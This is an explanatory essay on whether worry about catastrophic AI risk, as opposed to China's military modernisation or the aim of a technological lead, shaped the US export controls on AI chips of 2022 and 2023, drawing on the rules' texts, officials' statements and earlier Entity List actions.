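# Did concern about AI risk shape the US export controls on AI chips?

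## What were the chip controls, and what would it mean for them to owe something to AI risk concern?

The US export controls on AI chips are Commerce Department rules that restrict the sale to China of the most powerful AI processors, along with the machines, software and expertise for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that writes and enforces export controls, released the first of the rules on 7 October 2022 and tightened it on 17 October 2023. Officials justified both chiefly by China's military modernisation. It is harder to establish whether they were also concerned that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it, partly because writers on the subject use the word "risk" for very different things. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2024) held that concern over AI's "emerging risks" had driven some large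 policy shifts, most notably the chip controls, but that phrase covers both a better-armed China and an AI system that its own developers cannot control.

### Why advanced AI needs special chips

Training a modern AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding enormous arrays of numbers. An ordinary processor handles a wide range of tasks, a few at a time. An AI chip is designed to do many simple calculations at once, in exchange for worse performance on other work. *AI Chips*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines the category by this tradeoff. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does general mathematics in parallel. Google's Tensor Processing Units are more specialized and suit the operations of neural networks, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy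 (IAPS).

Policy writers call the processing power these chips supply "compute". Developers need it to train, run and improve a model, as CNAS (2026) noted. A frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability) takes thousands of chips working together, so the speed at which chips pass data to one another matters as well as the speed of each chip.

Very few companies can make such hardware. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the leading chips, and factories in Taiwan produce them. The factories depend on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, other tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and design software from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this supply chain segment by segment. China mostly bought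 chips from foreign companies. Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales there in 2022, according to an estimate cited in Gregory Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which CSIS published days after the first rule. China's most advanced processor manufacturer, SMIC, had only that year begun mass-producing a class of chip that Intel had been making since 2014.

### How an export control works

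The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each entry describes an item by its technical properties, and the regulations specify the destinations for which a seller needs a licence. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October 2022 rule, added entries for advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking machines.

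A sale that requires a licence can go ahead if officials approve it, so the effect of the requirement depends on the review policy, the standard officials use to judge applications. For most applications under the October 2022 rule, BIS adopted a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them with enough evidence. Allen described the result as legally a licence requirement but in practice a ban. For chip factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, BIS promised to judge applications for chipmaking equipment case by case. South Korean firms had invested heavily in such plants.

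Controls can also target specific buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations whose activities US officials consider contrary to national security or foreign policy interests, and exporters need a licence to supply them. BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015 because it believed that supercomputers the university had built with American processors were used for nuclear weapons work. The listing ended direct sales, but according to Allen it did nothing to stop purchases through shell companies, and the university went on to build new machines with the banned Intel chips.

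Most of this trade happens outside the United States, so BIS uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology or software. BIS had applied the rule to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). In October 2022 it created two more versions, covering advanced chips and supercomputers bound for China, and applied a stricter version to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. A Taiwanese factory that uses American tools therefore needs BIS's permission to make a high-end AI chip for a Chinese customer. The October 2022 controls also required American citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips, even if no American goods were involved, according to the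 law firm Wilson Sonsini (2022).

### From the August letters to the October 2023 rule

BIS officials began drafting the controls in spring 2022. They later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had drawn on public comments from 2018 and on information the National Security Council sent them in January 2022. GAO published their account in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* in December 2024.

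The government imposed the first restrictions by letter on 26 August 2022, telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 chip, the forthcoming H100 and any later chip of equal capability to China, Hong Kong or Russia (ITPro, *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*, citing Nvidia's filing). AMD received a similar instruction about its MI250. The companies disclosed the restrictions on 31 August, and Nvidia estimated that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (McGregor 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*). On 16 September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech on technology strategy that BIS later described as a preview of what followed.

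BIS released the October 2022 rule three weeks later. It restricted chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. It did not restrict the processors in games consoles. The rule also covered parts for Chinese supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced processors and memory. BIS issued it as an interim final rule so that officials could enforce it before the public had finished commenting, partly to prevent Chinese buyers from stockpiling.

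OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it.

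On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on AI chips and a companion rule on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia had by then designed chips that it could still legally sell to China because they exchanged data more slowly. BIS dropped the test of data-exchange speed and restricted chips based on their processing power alone or their processing power per unit of area. It also extended the licence requirement to all countries under a US arms embargo and to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operate, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

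### Three motives, and where they overlap

Someone with a military-use motive wants to keep chips from China's armed forces and security services, which might use them for weapons, intelligence or surveillance. The 2015 listing of the defence university is a clear example because it involved a known military buyer, a known product and a suspected weapons programme.

The strategic-lead motive concerns the whole economy, not only the military. If very capable AI might bring lasting military and economic advantage, a country would want to stay ahead in it even if none of the chips were used in missiles. Sullivan's September speech is the standard example. In GAO's summary, he said the United States had long used export controls to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain technologies, but now had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The view was common in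 Washington. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), in a report on BIS, noted that the government had repeatedly described technology as central to competition with China.

An official with a catastrophic-risk motive wants to prevent mass harm from the misuse, failure or loss of control of advanced AI, and cares less about the developer's nationality. If thieves copied a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the official would have reason to worry regardless of whether the company that trained it was in Shanghai or San Francisco.

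These motives overlap. An official who feared that a rival state would use AI to design a biological weapon could support the chip controls for all three reasons, because the rival's army would gain a weapon, its lead in AI would have given it the means, and the potential harm is on the scale that people worried about catastrophe have in mind. The official might be unable to say which reason weighed most. Similarly, a person who fears a loss of control may want American companies well ahead of Chinese ones so that they can slow down and test their systems without falling behind. That person will then argue for a lead in the same words as someone who wants it for its own sake.

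The motives would lead to different decisions in less dramatic cases. If a Chinese online retailer wanted ten thousand top chips and could prove that the army would never use them, an official concerned only with military use could approve the sale. An official concerned with the strategic lead would refuse it, because the retailer's success would add to China's strength in AI. An official concerned with catastrophe would ask what the retailer meant to train and with what safeguards, and would ask an American firm the same questions.

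Belief in powerful AI does not distinguish between the last two officials. Allen read the October 2022 rule as a sign that the administration believed AI could be transformative, and he was probably right. But that belief alone can make an official want a strategic lead, without any fear of accidents.

### What a motive could have changed

"Did AI risk concern cause the controls?" combines several questions. A motive might explain why the controls exist at all, why they came in autumn 2022 rather than two years earlier or later, or why they cover certain chips, machines, buyers and countries. It might also influence the justification officials give in the legal text, or how they talk about the controls in speeches and interviews, where they have more freedom.

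AI risk concern could have affected one aspect of the controls without affecting the others. Suppose the White House had decided to restrict chips for military reasons, and one adviser, worried about uncontrollable AI, had persuaded colleagues to limit the controls to hardware for training large models. The controls would then owe their scope to AI risk concern, but not their existence or justification. Alternatively, officials who had not considered AI catastrophe in 2022 might have begun to mention it in 2023 because audiences had started to ask about it, in which case only the rhetoric would have changed.

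ChatGPT appeared 54 days after the October 2022 rule, which BIS had started drafting months earlier, so the public alarm about AI in 2023 cannot have caused that rule. It could have affected the October 2023 rule and how officials spoke of both rules.

But people had worried about advanced AI long before ChatGPT, and some of them worked on policy. Compute governance, the idea that one can steer or limit AI development by controlling access to compute, does not depend on chatbots. Interest in chip controls also predates ChatGPT. *AI Chips*, published in April 2020, already referred readers to CSET's preliminary results on where in the supply chain export controls would work best. The early date makes influence possible but doesn't show that it happened. Showing that would require identifying someone who was worried about AI risk at the time, was close enough to the drafting to act on that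 worry, and changed something by doing so.

Showing that the controls had an effect does not replace identifying such a person. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* calls them arguably the most important compute governance regulations so far. That may well be true, but it would be equally true if everyone involved had been thinking only about missiles.

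### What would count as evidence

Legal texts are the best evidence of the official justification for the controls, but a poor guide to what else influenced them. BIS regulates exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, so its lawyers write justifications in those terms. For example, BIS sent the August letters under a provision that applies where there is an unacceptable risk of military use in China, Russia or a few other countries, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) explained. To use that power, officials had to cite that risk, whatever they privately feared, and they told Nvidia that its chips might reach a "military end use". If a rule mentioned AI escaping human control, that would be strong evidence for the catastrophic-risk motive, because nothing required officials to mention it. The absence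 of any such mention is only weak evidence against the motive.

Memoirs and interviews can reveal private reasons, but they come late, from people who know that AI turned out to matter and would like to have foreseen it. Even a friendly summary can be imprecise. For example, The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" as the aim of staying several generations ahead, which is close to the older policy that Sullivan said in 2022 was no longer enough. Memos, emails and published work from before October 2022 deserve more trust. An official's writing from 2021 about uncontrollable AI would be far better evidence of a catastrophic-risk motive than a recollection from 2026. If someone who designed the controls never mentioned the subject before 2023, that would be evidence against the motive.

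The design of the rules is harder to misrepresent afterwards, because companies have to comply with the written text. But the same design can serve several purposes. Chips that exchange data quickly are useful both for training large models and for the supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions. A ban on sales to every Chinese buyer could fit either the strategic-lead motive or the military-use motive. It looks like an attack on China's whole AI industry, which favours the first. But a purely military policy might also require it after the failure with the defence university, given military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian industry and its armed forces. The military-use motive would look weak only if officials turned away buyers whose civilian use they could verify, or restricted chips of little use to an army. A limit that stays fixed while chips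 elsewhere improve, so that China falls further behind each year, would be good evidence for the strategic-lead motive, and Allen expected such a limit in 2022. Evidence that officials were indifferent to China's commercial AI would count against that motive.

If concern about catastrophe shaped the controls, we would expect limits that depend on how dangerous a model is, not on its developer's country. But an export control cannot stop an American company from training a model at home, so the lack of domestic limits in the BIS rules is only weak evidence that officials were unconcerned about catastrophe. The evidence would be stronger if the same officials had opposed such limits, or shown no interest in them, elsewhere in government.

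If officials keep a restriction despite losing sales and diplomatic goodwill, they presumably value what it protects. Later decisions reveal less about the original motives when the government has changed. The Congressional Research Service reported that in August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit under the October 2023 limits, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. The officials who made that deal did not write the October 2022 rule, so their priorities are weak evidence of what their predecessors wanted.

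## What reasons did the government give in October 2022?

BIS explained its reasons in the preamble to the October 2022 rule, writing mostly about China's armed forces and, to a lesser extent, about surveillance and human rights. In speeches and briefings that autumn, officials added the broader aim of keeping as large a lead over China as possible. Neither the rule nor these speeches contain a warning that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe by accident or by escaping human control. Officials had a legal reason to leave such a warning out, though the law did not prevent them from including one.

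### The grounds in the rule

BIS started with military modernisation. The government had considered at length how advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment help a country improve its forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. BIS wrote that China had mobilised vast resources to modernise its defences.

BIS first cited ordinary military uses of advanced computing. It said Chinese forces were using the technology to make decisions, plan and manage logistics faster and more accurately. They were also using it to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which equipment adapts to the signals it encounters.

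BIS next discussed weapons of mass destruction, at greater length than any other reason. It said China was using advanced computing to improve the calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also quoted the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of April 2021, in which they expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. BIS used the same argument to justify restricting chipmaking equipment. A new transistor design called gate-all-around allows chips to run 50 percent faster than an older type and makes them naturally resistant to radiation. BIS acknowledged that such chips would have many commercial uses, but argued that faster chips would also help China model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles.

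BIS also objected to how China treated its own people, writing that China was using AI tools to monitor and track citizens without regard for their basic rights. When it explained why it would deny most licence applications by default, it cited the promotion of human rights around the world as one of the interests at stake. BIS placed 28 organisations under a stricter version of the foreign direct product rule, including the facial-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

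BIS cited China's policy of military-civil fusion to explain why a narrower rule would fail. Under earlier controls, Americans who helped foreign weapons programmes generally needed a licence only if they knew that their work contributed to a prohibited use. BIS argued that military-civil fusion had made this harder to know, so it required a licence even when Americans could not tell what a Chinese factory's advanced chips were for.

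### What BIS wrote about AI, and what it left out

The rule fills thirty pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and BIS mentioned artificial intelligence four times, all in one paragraph. BIS first described AI as a way to process and analyse data. It then noted that China intended to become the world leader in AI by 2030, described AI surveillance, and said it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

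BIS mentioned China's ambition to lead in AI by 2030 alongside the country's rapid progress in supercomputing, then went straight on to military uses. It did not argue that Chinese leadership in AI would be a danger in itself. It came closest to that argument when it wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips domestically would be contrary to US interests, without limiting this to harmful uses. But that sentence follows directly from the passage on nuclear weapons, so it can also be read as a military argument.

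The text contains nothing about AI accidents, loss of control, AI safety or artificial general intelligence. BIS also did not discuss misuse by terrorists, criminals or private companies. The word "terrorism" appears only because the chips also fall under the long-standing "anti-terrorism" category of export controls, which in this rule meant licence requirements for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

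BIS worried that advanced computing would make China's forces faster and more accurate. It described autonomous military systems and a growing nuclear arsenal within a page of each other, where accidents would have been an obvious concern, but it did not suggest that the systems might malfunction or that a commander might trust a faulty one.

### Sullivan's case for a larger lead

Three weeks before BIS released the rule, Sullivan (2022) gave a broader reason for restricting chips in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technology and national security. The GAO summary of the speech covers his main point, but the official transcript also includes his argument for it.

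Sullivan considered the old policy out of date. Under that policy, which he called a "sliding scale", officials could allow exports of older technology as long as American companies stayed a couple of generations ahead. He said that advanced logic chips, which perform calculations, and advanced memory chips, which store data, were so foundational to other technologies that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

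Sullivan's aim reflects the strategic-lead motive. The United States can widen its lead by slowing any Chinese use of advanced chips, whether in a missile laboratory or a hospital, so his aim does not require anyone to identify a harmful use. In the rule, however, BIS tied its aim of limiting China's AI to uses that threaten American interests.

The speech was less about AI than later discussion might suggest. Sullivan named three groups of technologies he expected to matter most in the coming decade: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. AI was one item in the first group, alongside microelectronics and quantum information systems. He called leadership in all three a national security imperative. That view doesn't require any unusual belief about AI, since it also covers batteries and wind turbines. Sullivan said that advances in computing were producing scientific discoveries, economic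 growth and military modernisation, but he did not claim that AI would soon exceed human abilities or give one country permanent dominance.

Sullivan also did not describe AI as dangerous in itself. On biotechnology, he said that scientists could now read, write and edit genetic code, and that this work, combined with advances in computing, promised breakthroughs in drugs and materials. People who worry about AI catastrophe often point to the same combination because it might help someone design a pathogen, but Sullivan mentioned only the benefits. The omission is not surprising, since he was presenting a strategy for American technological leadership to a sympathetic audience, but he could have chosen to mention the risk.

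Sullivan also gave military reasons in the speech. He said sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that well-designed export controls could prevent the spread of technology and also impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces on the battlefield. The passage is about Russia, not China, but it shows that he wanted a lead partly for military purposes.

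Outside analysts soon read the speech and the rule together. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, for example, treated the October controls as a fundamental change in export control strategy and quoted Sullivan's speech to explain the change, because BIS had not announced one in the rule itself.

### What BIS officials told exporters

Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, signed the October 2022 rule and linked it to Sullivan's speech herself. Six days after the rule's release, she held a public briefing for exporters. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, cited the speech and repeated Sullivan's argument that the United States should seek as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies. She said the new measures were meant to do that.

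The rule she had signed contains no such statement, so judging by what the official responsible for it said, its preamble gave an incomplete account of the government's aims. She volunteered the statement at the start of the briefing, under a heading on the rule's national security rationale, and had no need to describe a broader aim than the one in the legal text. This makes it less likely that she was only repeating the national security adviser's language out of loyalty to the White House.

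Kendler then used AI to illustrate the government's concerns. She quoted the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, which called AI "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology" because it has both civilian and military applications. The commission had also argued that machines able to perceive and act faster and more accurately than people would give an advantage in any field. This argument is close to Sullivan's reasoning and broader than anything in the rule. Kendler listed military planning, electronic warfare and facial recognition as specific dangers, most of which the preamble had also mentioned.

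Kendler added a danger that BIS had not put in the rule, which was that AI could help to create and spread disinformation that undermines democratic government and causes social unrest. This is a harm from misuse, and people concerned about AI risk worry about it too. But Kendler raised it in connection with China's efforts to develop and use AI, and all the other dangers she listed were also things that a government might do on purpose. When one exporter asked which AI parameters BIS had considered, she replied that the controls depended on the technical properties of chips and not on a definition of AI.

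The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given narrower reasons on the day of the release. In its press release for the rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Under Secretary Alan Estevez, who led the agency, said that his "north star" was to keep sensitive technologies with military applications from China's military, intelligence and security services. His statement closely matches the military-use motive. In the same release, Kendler referred to American technological leadership but linked it to values and to China's surveillance of its citizens. In the background notes, BIS described its recent company-specific restrictions as covering chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications". So officials knew that they were restricting the hardware for advanced AI in particular, even though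 they justified the restrictions by its military uses.

By November the emphasis was back on the armed forces. Kendler (2022) told a BIS technical advisory committee, in a second *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, that the agency had based the rule on national security and foreign policy, "not economic considerations". She may have meant that BIS was not trying to hold back China's economy, or that it had not let American companies' lost sales influence the rule. Either way, she was distancing the controls from commercial rivalry. That is slightly at odds with her endorsement of a lead that would bring advantages in every field. The two positions are compatible if officials wanted the lead only for security, but such a policy would still slow China's civilian economy.

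Asked about further guidance for exporters, Kendler explained that the rule applied to every organisation in China for technologies above the technical thresholds. She cited military-civil fusion and the potential security threat from "any use" of the restricted technologies. The second reason goes beyond military use. She also warned about AI "in the wrong hands". In context, the phrase referred to China's human rights abuses, though it could in principle also cover a terrorist group or a careless laboratory.

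### How the law influenced the choice of reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which supplied the national security and foreign policy grounds it had to cite. The Act also helps explain the emphasis on nuclear weapons. It directs the government to control Americans' activities related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. Chip factories are not on that list, as BIS summarised it, so to stop American engineers from helping such factories in China, BIS had to connect them with something on the list. It argued that advanced chips could contribute to nuclear and missile programmes, and much of the nuclear material in the preamble supports that argument. The concern may have been entirely sincere, but the space it received reflects what the law required BIS to show, so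 readers cannot use it to measure how much officials cared about nuclear weapons compared with AI.

BIS also had to give each new entry on the Commerce Control List an official reason for control, such as nuclear non-proliferation or missile technology. For the advanced chips it chose "regional stability" and created a new licence requirement for China on that basis. It referred only to China's demonstrated intent and ability to use the technology in ways that concerned the United States, and did not explain how a chip might destabilise a region. The requirement was unilateral, and BIS promised to replace it if an international export control group adopted a similar one. The label seems to have been mainly a legal way to act quickly and alone, and it is weak evidence of motive.

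The procedure also kept the explanation short. Agencies normally publish a proposed rule, collect comments and respond to objections before the rule takes effect. The Act exempts BIS from this process, and BIS claimed a second exemption because the rule involved a military or foreign affairs function. BIS could have restricted the chipmaking equipment under a section of the Act that requires a comment period, but it decided the matter was too urgent. The normal process would have left a longer public record, which might have included minor or contested reasons.

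### How much the silence shows

These legal pressures only partly explain the silence on catastrophic risk. National security and foreign policy are broad enough categories that BIS included the surveillance of Chinese citizens in them, and Kendler included disinformation. An official who feared uncontrollable AI could have written that a Chinese laboratory might build a system it could not control, and that the damage would spread beyond China. A more cautious official could have warned that an autonomous weapon might malfunction during a crisis over Taiwan, which would have been a natural argument under the heading of regional stability and a much more direct one than BIS gave.

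Officials had practical reasons not to warn that AI was dangerous in itself. BIS based the rule on China's demonstrated intentions and capabilities, and it could not have offered comparable evidence about future AI accidents. Such a warning would also have applied to American developers, whom the rule left alone. In October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, many exporters and allied governments would probably have found the idea strange. An official motivated by catastrophic AI risk might reasonably have decided that the military case was sufficient.

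The rule does not mention a catastrophic-risk motive, which is some evidence that its drafters did not have one, but I know of no plausible reading of the legal constraints on which the omission would settle the question. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the drafters did or did not have this motive, and that drafters without it would never have mentioned it. If drafters with the motive had a 20 percent chance of mentioning it, the omission should lower the reader's estimate that they had it from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If that chance was 50 percent, the estimate should fall to about 33 percent.

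The public statements deserve somewhat more weight because the statute did not dictate their wording. BIS also left the aim of a larger lead out of the rule, but Sullivan had announced that aim beforehand and Kendler repeated it within a week. If they had been comparably worried about catastrophe, they would probably have mentioned it at least in passing in one of these statements, and neither did. Still, both were speaking publicly about competition with China, and senior officials choose such words carefully. An adviser could have held the worry privately, or influenced which chips BIS restricted but not how it explained the restriction, without any change to the public texts of autumn 2022.

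## Would earlier China policy have produced the controls anyway?

By October 2022 the US government had spent more than seven years cutting individual Chinese organisations off from American computing hardware, without relying on a theory of advanced AI. BIS inherited nearly all the legal tools it used in the October 2022 rule. Rivalry with China would very probably have led to tighter controls on chipmaking machines and supercomputers, whoever worked in the White House. It is less clear that rivalry alone would have led officials to refuse the best AI chips to every buyer in China by that autumn. If private beliefs about AI made a difference, they most likely influenced that decision.

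### Supercomputers and the trouble with naming buyers

In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List, along with national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The centres housed the university's TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers, which BIS suspected were used for nuclear weapons work. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) set a policy of case-by-case review for licence applications involving all four organisations, but a presumption of denial for seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that BIS linked to a militant group. So in 2015 the government would still consider licensing sales of American hardware to a military university that it suspected of nuclear weapons work.

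In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the supercomputer maker Sugon, a computing institute owned by the Chinese army, and three chip companies connected to Sugon to its Entity List. According to *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), Sugon, the institute and China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had listed in 2015, were leading China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for export licences to all five new entities. It extended that policy to the university, which had kept buying under a different name from four addresses that BIS had not listed.

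The Biden administration continued this approach. In April 2021, after press reports that Chinese supercomputers were supporting research on hypersonic missiles, the Bureau of Industry and Security added four more supercomputing centres and three chip companies, including Phytium, to the Entity List. Its rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), cited support for China's military and its weapons of mass destruction programmes but did not mention hypersonics. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputing vital to "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons" and gave nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2021).

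WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, which draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts, reports that some who worked on the 2022 controls did not describe their worries as directly related to AI. They pointed to reports that a Chinese company might have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles. The description fits Phytium. Phytium's case also shows a weakness in the Entity List, because an ordinary listing stopped American companies from supplying Phytium but did not stop a factory in Taiwan from making the chips it had designed.

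### Huawei and the reach of American law

BIS found the remedy for that weakness in its campaign against Huawei, which began for reasons unrelated to AI. When BIS added Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories to the Entity List in May 2019, it relied on an indictment that accused Huawei of violating American sanctions on Iran (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). Outside experts suspected a broader aim, because Huawei was selling 5G network equipment around the world and Washington feared that Chinese spies could exploit it.

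The listing achieved much less than officials had promised. Allen later told The Wire China that suppliers argued their goods were not American exports because they had not been shipped from the United States. BIS responded in May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. Most such products had been outside US export controls until then, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's note *BIS Introduces Significant Restrictions on Huawei* (2020). BIS described the change as a way to "narrowly and strategically target" Huawei's chip supply, as quoted by the trade site Converge Digest. Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, dropped out of the market for several years.

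Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, told WIRED that everybody expected this unusual extension of American law to end with Huawei. Instead, officials started using it "like candy", as Estevez, the BIS chief, put it. In October 2022, BIS applied a stricter version to 28 Chinese organisations, all of which had supported the Chinese military's high-performance computing. This version combined the Huawei precedent with the supercomputer listings, so officials could have thought of it without new beliefs about AI.

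The government also applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Although the Russia controls came first, they seem to have been influenced by plans for China. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021 Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China. The Russian case may still have helped by showing that the rule could work against a whole country. But Allen attributed much of its success to the participation of every major chip-producing country except China, and the United States had no such coalition when it imposed the controls on China in October 2022.

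### SMIC and the chipmaking machines

The first Trump administration also tried to limit China's ability to make chips. It pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which factories need to make the most advanced chips. This request was relatively easy to grant, because an international export control agreement had covered such machines for years, as Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, pointed out. (Martijn Rasser was then at CNAS.)

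In December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC to the Entity List, citing military-civil fusion and evidence of SMIC's dealings with China's military industry. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Entry* (2020) set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, a label for the most advanced generations of manufacturing. BIS would decide case by case on everything else, including machines that could make both older and newer chips.

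A Commerce official admitted to reporters that SMIC could not yet make such chips, and called the measure a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). Officials also said they were pressing allies to adopt the same restrictions. They had not coordinated with President-elect Biden's team, but one official was "very confident" that the team would understand the national security case.

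He was right. Less than two years later, BIS applied the same idea to every factory in China and moved the limit for logic chips from 10 nanometres back to 16 or 14, when SMIC had already reached 14. Rasser and Wolf described the aim as freezing China's capabilities. Allen thought the United States was going further and trying to shut down SMIC's existing 14-nanometre production line. Even so, the 2022 factory controls were a short step from the SMIC listing. Chris McGuire, who worked on the later controls at the State Department, told The Wire China that the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

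### What Congress wanted

By 2022 an administration that acted against Chinese chip companies could expect support from both parties. Congress had just passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductors. Lawmakers were frustrated by how slowly BIS added Chinese companies to its lists, and some were furious that Apple was considering using memory chips from the Chinese manufacturer YMTC. Republicans praised the October 2022 rule and asked for more. Michael McCaul, the incoming chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, urged the administration to reach agreements with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies could otherwise replace American toolmakers in China. An amendment to the annual defence bill would have barred government contractors from supplying products with chips from SMIC, YMTC or another Chinese firm.

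This support made the rule politically easier to adopt. It is weaker evidence that Congress would have pushed a reluctant administration into the same rule, because these demands were about factories and named companies, not the sale of AI chips to China as a whole.

### What was new in October 2022

Most of the rule extended earlier policy, but the ban on advanced AI chips is harder to trace to that policy. The new rule restricted chips based on how powerful they were, rather than on who was buying them, as the Entity List had done. Allen noted in his CSIS paper that the limits applied even to an American company operating a data centre in China.

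Country-wide limits based on performance existed before the 2022 rule. The United States and its allies had long barred exports to China of the technology for supercomputers above a certain speed, and the United States had banned exports of anything specially designed for weapons. Rasser and Wolf considered the 2022 rule different because it covered unmodified commercial products. No other country controlled the chips, because ordinary businesses used them so widely.

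The chip ban also reversed an earlier strategy. According to WIRED, officials began working on restrictions on chipmaking tools as early as the transition between the two administrations. They reasoned that without the tools China could not produce a rival to Nvidia, so Chinese AI developers would keep depending on American suppliers. That plan required American companies to keep selling chips to China. Some officials then decided that dependence was not enough and the chips had to be cut off too. The Wire China likewise describes the AI chip controls as an extension of a plan that began with the tools.

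A government that only wanted leverage over China had good reasons to keep allowing chip sales. Critics of the August 2022 letters argued that blocking Nvidia's sales would hand its Chinese revenue to local competitors, which had lacked the customers to catch up. Allen considered this reasoning sound, but thought the October rule solved the problem by denying those competitors the software and factories they needed. That explains how the government could ban the chips without helping Nvidia's Chinese competitors, but not why officials wanted a ban.

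### The case that rivalry was enough

The simplest explanation is that blocking sales only to named buyers had failed, so even an official concerned only with military use had a reason to refuse every buyer in China. In Allen's summary, the administration was telling Beijing that if China would not separate its military from its industry, the only realistic way to keep chips from the military was to end all sales to the country.

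There was also an administrative reason to use a performance limit, which doesn't require officials to keep track of company names. A committee of several departments has to approve every addition to the Entity List, while a Chinese buyer can set up a new shell company within days or weeks. BIS had not managed to list Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, in time for the October 2022 rule, although Cambricon's customers included companies that supplied supercomputers to the Chinese military.

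Rasser and Wolf's assessment is good evidence that someone could support the whole rule without expecting AI to transform the world. They thought the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right, and described the controls as aimed "squarely" at military modernisation, weapons development and surveillance. They knew the chips mattered for AI, but their expectations were modest. They discussed deep learning's difficulty with cause and effect, and suggested that future methods might need less compute. This was part of their case for acting at once. Some critics wanted to save the restrictions for later because the compute used to train leading models was doubling about every ten months, so restricting chips would have more effect each year. Rasser and Wolf replied that nobody could forecast the technology well enough to rely on that.

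Their support is not quite independent of the rule's designers, since Wolf was then also a fellow at CSET, where several of the designers had worked. They also endorsed the policy after the government had adopted it, which takes less conviction than proposing it. In 2015, when Wolf was assistant secretary for export administration, the government was still reviewing sales to the defence university case by case.

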